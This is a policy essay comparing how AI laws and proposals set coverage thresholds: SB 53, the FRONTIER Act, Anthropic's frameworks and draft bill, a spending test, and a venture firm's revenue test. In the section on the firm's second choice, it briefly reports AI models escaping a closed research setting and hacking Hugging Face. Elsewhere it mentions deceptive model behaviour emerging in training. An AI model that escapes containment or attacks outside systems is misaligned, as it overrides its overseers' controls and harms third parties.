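The bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in the areas it covers, and Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets of this clause. The federal thresholds would then affect companies that states already regulate. For example, a developer with $600 million in annual revenue and $200 million in annual AI development spending has the full duties in California, but would have only the basic federal duties because its three-year spending totals $600 million.

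### The sponsors' reasons

The announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), includes one direct defence of the spending test. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said that tying coverage to substantial investment in AI research and development would spare smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape". He said the bill would cover only "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models.

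Franklin's reason fits the upper tiers better than the lowest one, which has no size test. Under the June draft, a startup that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations would have had no duties if its revenue was below $50 million, but the July bill gives it some. His reason also supports a high spending threshold in general, but it doesn't explain why the threshold should be $1 billion over three years or why the test should also require $50 million in revenue.

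Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said that researchers, experts and civil society advocates had helped improve the June draft. He did not say whether any of them had asked for the spending test. The bill's text emphasizes danger more than regulatory burden. The Under Secretary may only raise the thresholds, and any update must aim to cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the others.

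### Anthropic's June 2026 framework

Anthropic published a fuller proposal in the same month as the House discussion draft. Its *Advanced AI Framework* covers developers of models that require more than 10^25 operations if they either earn more than $500 million a year in AI-derived revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

| | Anthropic, July 2025 | Anthropic, June 2026 |
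|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Suggested as one possible test, with no figure | More than 10^25 operations |
| Revenue threshold | About $100 million a year | More than $500 million a year, adjusted for inflation |
| Revenue that counts | Not specified | AI-derived revenue only |
| Spending threshold | About $1 billion a year on research or capital | More than $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
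| How the revenue and spending tests combine | Unclear | Passing either is enough |

The compute threshold is a tenth of SB 53's, which extends coverage to developers whose models California does not count as frontier models. The revenue threshold narrows coverage because it is five times the 2025 figure and counts only AI-derived revenue. Banks, retailers and other companies that earn most of their money elsewhere are less likely to meet it, though they could still be covered through their spending.

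The lower compute threshold would matter mostly for large companies, because a startup below both financial thresholds is exempt whatever model it trains. Anthropic based the scope on its current understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model requires. It noted that this amount may fall over time, in which case a capabilities test might make sense. It also wanted a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year.

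The spending test in Anthropic's framework no longer mentions capital spending, so it could again treat developers that buy chips differently from those that rent them. The FRONTIER Act's definition avoids this problem, and the framework would probably need a similar definition before a legislature could use it.

The 2026 framework would also require far more of the developers it covers than the 2025 proposal, which was mostly about disclosure. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that "transparency alone is not sufficient" and added an independent evaluator with access to the developer's most capable models and its unredacted risk reports. Developers would have to maintain a security programme, test their own defences and publish a risk report at least every six months. Anthropic also set out ways for a government to block or deter unsafe models, including fines and bans on further deployment, but did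 not choose among them.

Heavier duties are a plausible reason for a higher revenue threshold, though Anthropic did not say so. A company with $100 million in revenue could publish a safety framework more easily than it could support regular outside evaluations. Anthropic's framework has only one tier, so a developer just below both financial thresholds would have none of these duties, not even incident reporting.

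### How the tests sort four developers

The developers in this table are invented. Each has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, has no affiliates, earns all its revenue from AI and has had the same annual revenue and spending for three years. All the spending shown is on AI research and development.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Annual AI spending | SB 53 | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic, June 2026 |
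|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory | $5 billion | $8 billion | Large | Large | Very large | Covered |
| Lean company selling model access | $600 million | $200 million | Large | Large | Lowest tier | Covered |
| Laboratory with early sales | $20 million | $400 million | Lower tier | Exempt | Large | Exempt |
| Laboratory with no product yet | $5 million | $2 billion | Lower tier | Exempt | Lowest tier | Covered |

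The four proposals have the same result only for the established laboratory. The June discussion draft would have exempted the laboratory with early sales entirely, while the July FRONTIER Act would require it to publish a framework and pay for yearly audits. Only Anthropic's framework would place its main duties on the laboratory with no product, because a developer can qualify through spending without any revenue. It is also the only proposal that would exempt the laboratory with early sales while covering a developer that earns less.

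### Anthropic's October draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said that the draft translated the framework's ideas into legislative language and that it did not include everything Anthropic would like to see in law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and criticises his statement.

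24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported that the draft kept the compute threshold of 10^25 operations. It also reported an objection from David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, that the bill would eventually reach most of Silicon Valley. That would be surprising if the draft also kept the framework's financial thresholds, because few startups earn $500 million a year from AI or spend $1 billion on research. Cimino's description makes it likely that the draft kept some financial test, but it does not establish the figures.

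Most of the criticism from safety advocates was about other parts of the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves without a licence, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. Hashim credited the draft with good provisions on company security. A bill can cover more developers than its rival and still require less of them, so comparing thresholds alone would miss much of the difference between the two texts.

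Anthropic promised to revise the draft's wording on preemption, which it called "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Cimino also said it was probably time to revisit the "risk thresholds", meaning the level of harm that would justify blocking a model, which the draft took from California law. Changing that level would not change which developers the bill covers. The compute threshold was still in dispute at the end of November. Sacks renewed his objection to it after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation (EconoTimes, 2026, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

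### Where the federal proposals stand

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's federal proposal, also from June 2026, as a plan for Congress to codify recent and pending state laws, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and then preempt the states. If Congress copied California's and New York's definitions along with their duties, the main federal threshold would be $500 million in annual revenue, with no spending test.

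None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Anthropic's text is a discussion draft that it shared with a small number of congressional offices, and it has no formal standing. The FRONTIER Act is a bill of the 119th Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. If it does not pass by then, its supporters would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, and they could change the spending test when they do.

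## The case for regulating companies that spend heavily on AI

The FRONTIER Act combines a spending test with tests of compute and revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan had argued for a simpler law that could cover a company based on its spending alone. The Carnegie Endowment published their paper on 7 July 2025, the same day as Anthropic's first proposal, and both used a figure of $1 billion a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought frontier AI regulation should, at least for now, mainly help the public and policymakers find out how large the risks are. A law with that purpose has to apply before anyone knows which models are dangerous.

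### The sample clause

Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative clause has two parts. The first defines the activity as developing or training advanced models on broad data with the "express or foreseeable aim" of giving them general abilities comparable to human ones. The second covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on that activity in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, regardless of its sales or how many computing operations it uses.

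The definition depends on the aim of the work, so a carmaker's spending on self-driving software would probably not count, though it probably would under the FRONTIER Act. The word "foreseeable" prevents a company from avoiding coverage just by describing general research as something narrower.

A threshold that includes what a company "plans to spend" would cover a well-funded new laboratory in its first year, though plans change and outsiders rarely see them. Ball's model bill from later in 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, leaves out planned spending and sets the threshold at $1 billion over the preceding 36 months, with affiliates included. The FRONTIER Act uses the same sum and period but adds the compute and revenue conditions. Ball's draft gives a newly covered developer 120 days to publish its safety framework, starting when its audited accounts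 first show that it has passed the threshold. If a laboratory passed $1 billion in February, the 120 days might not start until auditors finished that year's accounts, about a year later.

### Which operations count

The argument against compute thresholds begins with the difficulty of measuring training compute. When legislators first wrote these thresholds, people in the field assumed that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from much of the internet, used about 99 percent of training compute. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, observers estimated that later stages used 10 to 20 percent and expected that share to grow. Much of this later training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its better answers.

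Developers also use existing models to write synthetic training data, and they restart runs that crash. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining, 1 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, 2 × 10^25 for synthetic data and 1 × 10^25 to repeat work after a crash. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the usual threshold of 10^26, but counting only pretraining and reinforcement learning gives 8 × 10^25, which is below it.

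SB 53 counts reinforcement learning, but its definition leaves the other two questions open. The EU AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, and Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, thought regulators would have to interpret this phrase quite broadly to cover what makes newer models capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected even harder cases. If a model above the threshold invents a more efficient design, and the developer uses it to train a model below the threshold, should the law cover the second model too? Two states with the same threshold could answer differently, and a developer could choose whichever reading kept it below the threshold.

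A spending test avoids most of these questions, which is probably its clearest advantage. Synthetic data, crashed runs and failed experiments all cost money, and the sample clause counts that money regardless of which model it went into. But if models come to learn continuously while serving customers, someone would have to decide how much of the cost of serving customers was research. Ball would count spending "predominantly attributable" to frontier research, and companies could dispute what "predominantly" means.

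These disputes matter only for companies near a threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, reported that OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which is clearly above a $1 billion threshold. A developer with a training run of 10^27 operations is just as clearly above a compute threshold. Which test produces more disputes depends on how many developers are near each threshold.

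The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer itself. It considered compute the closest available fit to a standard that is clear, verifiable and related to risk. Heim and Koessler pointed out that outsiders can check compute without exposing a developer's secrets. Checking a spending figure, by contrast, requires access to the company's books. In practice, however, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves. Even a good independent check would solve only part of the problem, because a cloud provider can confirm how long its chips ran but may not know whether the law should count the work as training.

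### A strong model that probably fell below the line

In September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan concluded that SB 1047 "almost certainly" would not have covered o1-mini.

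OpenAI had not published o1-mini's training compute, so the estimate relies on a Microsoft research paper that put the model at about 100 billion parameters, a figure that could be wrong. A common rule of thumb multiplies parameters by training tokens (fragments of words) and then by six. With 15 trillion tokens, which Caputo gives as typical for leading models, o1-mini would have needed about 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. Reinforcement learning would have had to use ten times as much compute as pretraining to reach the threshold, so the conclusion holds even if the parameter count is wrong by a fair amount.

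Models like o1 also improve when they use more computing power to answer, known as inference compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) illustrates this with a capability that would take 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but only 10^24 if it reasons longer or tries repeatedly. Its survey of existing compute thresholds found none that attached duties to inference. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), the extra training that teaches a model to use inference compute well can also require little computing power.

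Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than the earlier GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's yearly spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with its next flagship model, so the drop may have been temporary.

How much these examples weaken the case for a compute threshold depends on how the law uses the threshold. SB 1047 used compute to select models, so it would not have covered o1-mini. SB 53 uses compute to select developers as well. A small model like o1-mini would not need its own transparency report, but the company would still have its other duties if it had done a single training run above the threshold.

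### Risks that belong to the company

Some dangers do not come from any particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer that guards a powerful training algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it and uses it to build its own models. Another developer fails to vet its staff, and an insider sabotages its safety systems. A third uses a model internally to trade on financial markets, and the danger depends partly on the staff and other software working with the model. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, as when a capable agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons is paired with a weaker model that has it.

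Another difficulty with rules written around models is deciding when a model is new, because developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to other software. Under SB 53, for example, someone has to decide which modifications are substantial enough to need a new transparency report. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that developers report regularly on whatever they are training, storing or deploying, and file extra reports before decisions that could sharply raise capability or risk.

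These are good arguments for duties that cover the whole company, but weaker arguments for choosing companies by their spending, because a law can select developers with a compute threshold and then regulate their security, staffing and internal use. The paper acknowledges this and calls such a law a possible "intermediate step". SB 53 already works partly this way, since large frontier developers must send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state.

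The spending test can cover a company that has valuable research but no very large model. A laboratory could spend $1.5 billion a year on experiments that each stay below 10^26 operations, and SB 53 would not apply to it. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for only a small share of research compute spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

### Stable companies and scarce regulators

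Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, so legislators would need to revise a spending threshold less often. They estimate that five to ten US companies build frontier systems. A legislator with no technical training can more easily follow which companies are spending billions than which training method now produces the best results.

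The case for regulating companies that spend heavily on AI is stronger than the case for any specific dollar threshold. OpenAI's $50 billion commitment for 2026 was roughly triple its compute budget for 2025. Leading companies remain covered when spending grows this quickly, but companies well behind the frontier can also cross a fixed $1 billion threshold.

A high spending threshold would spare startups and let the government's few AI specialists concentrate on a handful of companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast this with a compute threshold, which covers more developers as computing gets cheaper unless someone keeps raising it. A high revenue threshold would also spare startups, so that benefit alone is not a reason to choose a spending threshold over a revenue one.

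The case for a spending threshold is more persuasive when the alternative is a test of dangerous capability. If a bad test result brought a developer under the law, developers would have a reason not to run the test. Governments currently depend on these companies for much of what they know about the risks, so losing those results could be serious. A spending threshold gives a developer no reason to avoid testing its own models.

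### The comparison with banks and drugs

US law regulates many financial companies as whole entities, with requirements that vary by size, while drug law starts from the individual product. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to how the risks arise. Financial products change quickly, and a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug development is slow, and once a pill has left the factory, little that the company does can make it more dangerous. They consider frontier AI more like banking. *Certified Safe* (2024) explores the alternative of having a regulator approve frontier AI roughly as regulators approve drugs.

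The comparison with banks works well for models that a developer runs on its own servers, because the developer can change the model or its safeguards at any time and one lapse can affect every customer at once. It works less well for models that anyone can download, because the developer's later conduct has little effect on copies already on other people's computers. In this respect downloadable models resemble the pill, although people can modify a model far more easily than a drug.

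Banking is also an awkward precedent for a single cut-off. Regulators oversee small banks too, and larger banks have additional duties. This arrangement looks more like the tiers of SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act than the sample clause.

The comparison also does not favour research spending as the measure of size, because Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the systemic risk from AI by imagining a system with hundreds of millions of users that handles billions of dollars of commerce a day. The number of users, or even revenue, would measure that risk better. Their argument for the spending test is stronger for the other risks they discuss, such as theft, sabotage and deceptive behaviour that emerges during training, because these can arise before a company has any users.

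### Before the first customer

A laboratory has to pay for chips and researchers long before it sells anything. Suppose one spends $400 million in its first year, $900 million in its second and $1.5 billion in its third, and earns $600 million from its first product in its fourth. If it spends evenly within each year, it passes the threshold in Ball's draft about eight months into the second year. The Carnegie clause covers it from the start of the third year, when it plans to spend more than $1 billion. It becomes a large frontier developer under SB 53 only at the start of the fifth year.

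Safe Superintelligence, the laboratory that Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, is the obvious real example of a company that spends heavily on AI without earning revenue. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, the newsletter post in which Ball presented his draft, named it as a company that was spending heavily and meant to release nothing until it had built superintelligence. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the company still had no product or revenue, but had a valuation of $32 billion and planned to increase its compute tenfold within a year. By late August it had raised $7 billion and might have been close to unveiling a language model, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). These figures do not prove that its spending had passed $1 billion, because it may not have spent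 all the money it raised. However, a revenue test could cover it only by counting its affiliates' sales.

The same post cites Character.AI, which makes popular companion chatbots, as the reverse case. Ball thought it probably had enough users to matter but did not spend enough on research to need a safety framework. His draft would therefore separately require developers to publish a description of how their models are meant to behave if they have at least 25 million monthly users and minors might use their products.

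Heavy spending on AI shows that a company is trying to build something powerful, but some companies will spend $1 billion and fail. Covering a few companies that fail seems a minor drawback for a law that mainly requires disclosure.

### If dangerous capabilities spread

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise two objections to their own proposal. The first is that companies could split their spending among subsidiaries, which they answer by pointing to existing legal tools for treating linked companies as one. They worry more that models well behind the frontier might one day help many people make biological weapons, and that a rule for the largest spenders would miss most of the developers who built those models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had already objected that thresholds based on a developer's characteristics can miss important small companies.

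They reply that the spending test would still be necessary in such a world, but no longer enough. The most advanced developers would still create risks that others did not, including new kinds of deception by models and more severe versions of familiar dangers. They "do not have any very good answer" to the risks that come from behind the frontier. If only a few companies had the dangerous capability, a second company-based rule might work. They also consider restricting the use or possession of powerful models, which they think would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They are more confident about investing in defences for critical infrastructure.

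Such an answer may be needed fairly soon after a capability first appears. *Certified Safe* points out that "today's frontier models are tomorrow's lightweights". Epoch AI found that OpenAI was spending about ten times as much on compute as MiniMax or Z.ai, and observed that a company at the frontier has to pay for many experiments to learn which ideas work. Companies that follow can avoid some of that cost. Spending is therefore a better sign of who is likely to reach a dangerous capability first than of who will have it a year or two later.

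If dangers usually appear first at companies that spend heavily, those companies' disclosures can warn the government about what cheaper models will soon be able to do. This strengthens the claim that the spending test would remain necessary. However, Caputo expected that if pretraining stopped being the main route to better models, many more companies would produce frontier models by more varied methods. A new danger might then appear first at a company that no spending test covered. OpenAI's rising budget suggests that the leading companies still expect scale to be worth the money, but it doesn't rule out a competitor matching them for less.

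Given this reply, a legislature has two options for smaller developers. It could wait for the warning and then pass another law, but the capability might spread before that law passes. Or it could give every developer of a capable model some basic duties from the start, such as incident reporting, and use spending to decide which developers have heavier ones. The lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act roughly follows the second option. It relies on a compute threshold, which brings back the problems of measurement, but wrongly placing a developer in that tier burdens it much less than wrongly requiring a yearly audit.

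## The case for exempting startups by revenue alone

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, would base the exemption on revenue alone, without considering spending. Guido Appenzeller, an investing partner at the firm, and Matt Perault, its head of AI policy, made the case in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (2025), six weeks before Anthropic published its proposal. They wrote that legislators usually have large platforms in mind and often ask how to exempt "Little Tech", the firm's name for startups.

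### Large budgets and small companies

In many industries, a company that spends a lot is a large company. Appenzeller and Perault give the example of construction, where an expensive building is usually built by a large developer, so a law could identify large developers by what their buildings cost. They think this approach fails in AI because a few researchers with a promising idea can raise a very large sum and spend much of it on computing before they have anything to sell.

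In a later conversation between the two men, the firm's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, Appenzeller described a typical AI startup as seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a background in law or politics. If one of them worked full time on compliance, that would take up a seventh of the company's staff. He also said that some startups had spent $100 million on training within their first twelve months. The original RAISE Act began to cover developers at that total.

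Andreessen Horowitz would object even to a compute threshold that legislators kept perfectly up to date because, Perault said, it would still cover startups at the frontier, where the firm wants them to compete. Ball and Ramakrishnan also start from the fact that AI companies spend heavily before they earn anything, but they want the law to apply during that early period because the danger may arise then. Andreessen Horowitz wants it to wait until companies have the money to comply.

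### What one distilled model cost

Appenzeller and Perault illustrate the problem with training-cost thresholds using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek made by distillation. The model's cost depends on how many stages of its development one counts. In their simplified account, DeepSeek started with its own open model, V3, and used automated reinforcement learning to get reasoning traces, which are worked answers that show each step. It then used selected traces to fine-tune Llama-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters.

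| What the count includes | Appenzeller and Perault's estimate |
|---|---|
| The final training run only | Under $1,000 |
| The research that produced the reasoning traces | Very likely millions of dollars |
| All the related research and development at DeepSeek and Meta | Close to $1 billion |

The highest figure is about a million times the lowest. All three are the firm's own estimates. The article attributes the lowest to R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, but the calculation describes a much smaller model with 70 billion parameters. The figure is plausible for the smaller model. By the usual rule of thumb, a million traces of 1,000 tokens each would take about 4 × 10^20 operations. That is about 370 hours on one A100 chip at full speed, or roughly $740 at a rental price of $2 an hour. Longer traces could raise the cost to thousands of dollars, but that would hardly affect the argument.

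A legislature can settle part of this by specifying which spending counts. Much of the $1 billion would not have counted under SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act, which considered only the cost of computing. The middle figure is harder, because the RAISE Act covered a distilled model if the computing cost more than $5 million, and a developer could have argued over whether that cost included producing the traces.

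Startups that build on other companies' models may also lack the information to calculate a model's training cost. Appenzeller and Perault imagine a developer that spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that another developer spent $40 million training. If the law counts both sums, the startup needs to know what the original developer spent, and developers often release open models without that information. If the law counts only the $10 million, the calculation is easy, but that figure is a poor guide to how capable the model is.

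### The argument against Anthropic's spending test

Appenzeller and Perault warned that treating small developers as "Big Tech" because of what they spend on training would make it even harder for them to compete. They were writing about compute and training cost, but their argument counts directly against the spending half of Anthropic's proposal. The spending test adds laboratories that rely on investors' money, which is the group their firm most wants to exempt.

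The DeepSeek example is a much weaker objection to Anthropic's test, which measures a company's total spending rather than the cost of a particular model. DeepSeek and Meta would each add up their own research spending, and nobody would have to divide the cost of Llama among the companies that later built on it.

The strength of the firm's argument also depends on the size of the threshold. The startups that Appenzeller described had raised or spent somewhat more than $100 million, whereas Anthropic suggested a threshold of $1 billion a year. A laboratory with that budget may employ no lawyers, but it could hire ten people at $500,000 each for 0.5% of its spending. The argument is therefore strong against the $100 million total in the original RAISE Act but fairly weak against Anthropic's figure. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses the firm's concern by keeping a developer with $50 million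 or less in revenue over three years in the lowest tier, whatever it spends.

### What revenue shows about a company

A company with high revenue has built a product and found customers, so Appenzeller and Perault argue that it can afford lawyers and accountants. Appenzeller said that most companies have such staff by the time their annual revenue reaches about $500 million, which is also California's threshold. Both also consider a revenue threshold easier to administer. A startup can find its revenue in its accounts without knowing how the model it built on was trained.

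They admit that revenue can overstate what a company can afford, since a developer with substantial sales may have even larger training costs. Appenzeller also knew of an exception to his rule about staff, a company that still had only tens of employees when it reached an annual run rate of $500 million after selling its product for about 15 months. a16z warned that SB 53 would put this company in the same category as Google and Microsoft.

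That warning omits two conditions in SB 53. The revenue test uses actual revenue from the preceding calendar year, while a run rate projects a full year from recent sales. The law also applies only to frontier developers, so a company that sells an application built on other developers' models has no duties under it, however much it earns.

The firm's article suggests that legislators might borrow much higher thresholds than California's from proposals on competition in technology markets, such as the $550 billion cutoff in a federal bill. It says a Texas proposal of $100 billion in revenue would probably still separate startups from larger companies, and it criticises a Colorado proposal of $5 million as far too low. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV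 for AI'* (Kahn, 2026), so a $100 billion threshold would have exempted it. A legislature could accept the argument for measuring revenue but reject thresholds this high, because they would exempt companies far larger than a seven-person startup.

Andreessen Horowitz has a financial interest in the exemption because it owns stakes in startups that would benefit. Appenzeller attends their board meetings, so he is well placed to describe their difficulties and has a reason to emphasise them. He does not name the companies in his examples, which makes the examples hard to check.

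### A second choice for the firm

Perault said the most common criticism of the article was that good policy would be better than exemptions from bad policy, and he thought this was fair. The firm would prefer laws against harmful uses of AI, and small companies would have to obey those laws too. Appenzeller gave the example of image generators, which the law already forbids from producing child sexual abuse material. Nearly all of these sites filter their output to prevent it. The firm therefore supports a revenue threshold to limit the reach of laws on AI development that it would rather not have.

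Rules about use work less well when harm comes from a model that is still in the laboratory. In late 2025, Appenzeller doubted that current models posed such dangers, partly because they could work alone for a few hours at most, and only on very simple tasks. That judgment now looks much weaker. In July 2026, as Kahn reports, models that OpenAI was keeping in a closed research setting escaped and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's revenue is well above any threshold a state has adopted, but a laboratory with no customers could have a similar accident.

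### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies use regulation to their own advantage, for instance by supporting rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Large AI developers that ask for regulation invite this suspicion, and in October 2025 a senior official accused Anthropic of regulatory capture.

The dispute began when Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, shared an essay arguing that people should acknowledge the dangers of AI to tame it (Axios, *New AI battle*, 2025). David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was harming startups (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*,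 2025).

Clark called the attack "perplexing". He replied that simple rules could help the whole industry if they had thresholds to protect startups, and he compared disclosure to the labels on food and medicine, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic* reports that he also told Sacks that working with startups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and on the need for a federal standard.

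Dario Amodei replied to the accusation a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He wrote that SB 53 exempts any company with annual gross revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that damaging startups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them are its customers.

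Both of Amodei's points need some qualification. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue is exempt from SB 53's main duties, but it must still publish basic transparency reports and report serious incidents. The early version that Anthropic proposed also had a much lower revenue threshold and a spending test. Most startups that buy access to Claude do not train frontier models, so SB 53 would not apply to them anyway. Only the few startups that compete with Anthropic might suffer from a rule on frontier developers, and Anthropic has less reason to protect them.

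Part of Sacks's complaint is about the number of state laws more than any single law. In December 2025 he said that "50 different states running in 50 different directions" would be hard on small companies, according to Bloomberg's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025). SB 53's exemption does not solve this problem, because a laboratory could be exempt from California's main duties due to its low revenue and still face the full duties in a state that bases its threshold on spending, as Michigan's HB 4668 proposed.

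### What an incumbent gains from exempting its rivals

An established company that wanted to use SB 53 against startups would have little reason to support the exemption, because it spares smaller rivals the cost of producing safety frameworks and risk summaries while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still have to pay it. Such a company would also prefer a low threshold. Anthropic suggested $100 million, but it endorsed SB 53 after legislators had raised the figure to $500 million, and it used the higher figure in its own framework in 2026. Kahn reports that when Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, Amodei said Anthropic tries "very hard" to design proposals that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors.

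Anthropic could still benefit from the rule in its competition with other large developers. It published a safety framework before SB 53 required one, so the law probably raised its costs less than those of a rival that had done less. In its endorsement, Anthropic wrote that without such a law, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and that SB 53 would create "a level playing field". This helps Anthropic commercially, but it is also a good public reason for the law, since it stops careful companies from losing business to careless ones.

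Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* reported that the company's reputation for safety was also helping it win large business customers. It is unclear whether disclosure rules add to that advantage. They give customers more documents to compare, but they also require Anthropic's large rivals to publish what Anthropic once published voluntarily.

Large developers gain a more direct advantage over startups as the startups grow, because a new competitor takes on the full duties just as it becomes a serious commercial threat. If the duties cost every company the same amount, a developer with $500 million in revenue would pay 130 times as large a share of its revenue as one with $65 billion. Kahn, who supports regulation, accepts that large companies probably find it easier to comply, as large restaurant chains do with food safety rules, but points out that San Francisco still has more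 than 3,000 restaurants. How much this advantage matters for AI developers depends on what compliance costs.

The spending test is the best evidence for critics who question Anthropic's motive. It is the part of Anthropic's proposals that would place the full duties on a rival with no revenue, and Anthropic kept it in 2026 even though neither California nor New York had adopted it. But there is also a strong safety argument for covering such a laboratory, so the test is not proof of Anthropic's motive. The same is true of the framework's compute threshold of 10^25 operations, which Sacks objected to in 2026.

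Large companies can also influence a law by weakening it. *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, translates a long post that Amodei wrote in December 2026. He said that those who wrote SB 53 had to compromise until at least one large AI company besides Anthropic would at least stay neutral. He also said that he had read economic theory on regulatory capture while working on SB 1047, and had concluded that capture is real in some industries but that critics' use of the idea against AI regulation makes little sense. Yet by his own account, large developers had something close to a veto over the bill's contents. This influence pushed towards lighter duties and did not depend on burdening startups.

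People on both sides of this dispute had interests in it. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, notes that Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic against Sacks, is a partner at a venture firm that has invested in the company. Some supporters of regulation are also suspicious of the large developers. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thought it foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

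### Whether a startup could reach $500 million

Cesar Fernandez, who leads Anthropic's relations with US state and local governments, told Maxwell Zeff of WIRED in July 2026 that it's "hard to imagine a startup meeting" a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue.

Zeff disagreed, saying that Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral might reach such thresholds fairly soon. These startups have each raised billions of dollars, though their revenue was still far below Anthropic's or OpenAI's. He acknowledged that they are unusual startups, but they are also possible competitors of Anthropic. Judging by Appenzeller's unnamed company, revenue can grow this quickly even with a very small staff. Amodei said that Anthropic's own run rate rose from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months of 2025.

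Fernandez's claim is reasonable for ordinary startups, nearly all of which will never train a frontier model. It is much less convincing for the few that will, because investors who put billions into building one normally expect it to earn billions. His claim also covers only the revenue threshold in Anthropic's own framework, and a well-funded startup could reach the spending threshold before it sold anything.

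Zeff thought Fernandez would do better to argue that any company able to develop a powerful model should follow the same rules, because the risks are the same. That argument would justify covering Anthropic's newest competitors, but it would also weaken the case for the exemption that Clark and Amodei had used to answer Sacks.

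## The case for following the model's danger, whoever built it

Zeff suggests that any company able to develop a powerful model should follow the same rules. Critics who want duties to depend on a model's danger hold a similar view. Most of them accept that nobody can yet measure danger directly, so they would use training compute to find the models worth checking, then base the heavier duties on what those models can do.

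### A small builder does not make a model safer

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, argues in *More on SB 53* (2025) that if legislators regulate models trained with more than 10^26 operations because of what those models might do, the developer's revenue is irrelevant, since a model of that size "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it".

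Chilson thinks that the risks are small, that SB 53 would barely reduce them, and that its costs exceed its benefits for companies of every size, so he was not asking California to cover startups. Legislators could remove the inconsistency he describes either by extending the duties to small developers or by dropping them for large ones. His argument favours extension only for people who already think the duties are worthwhile for a company like Google.

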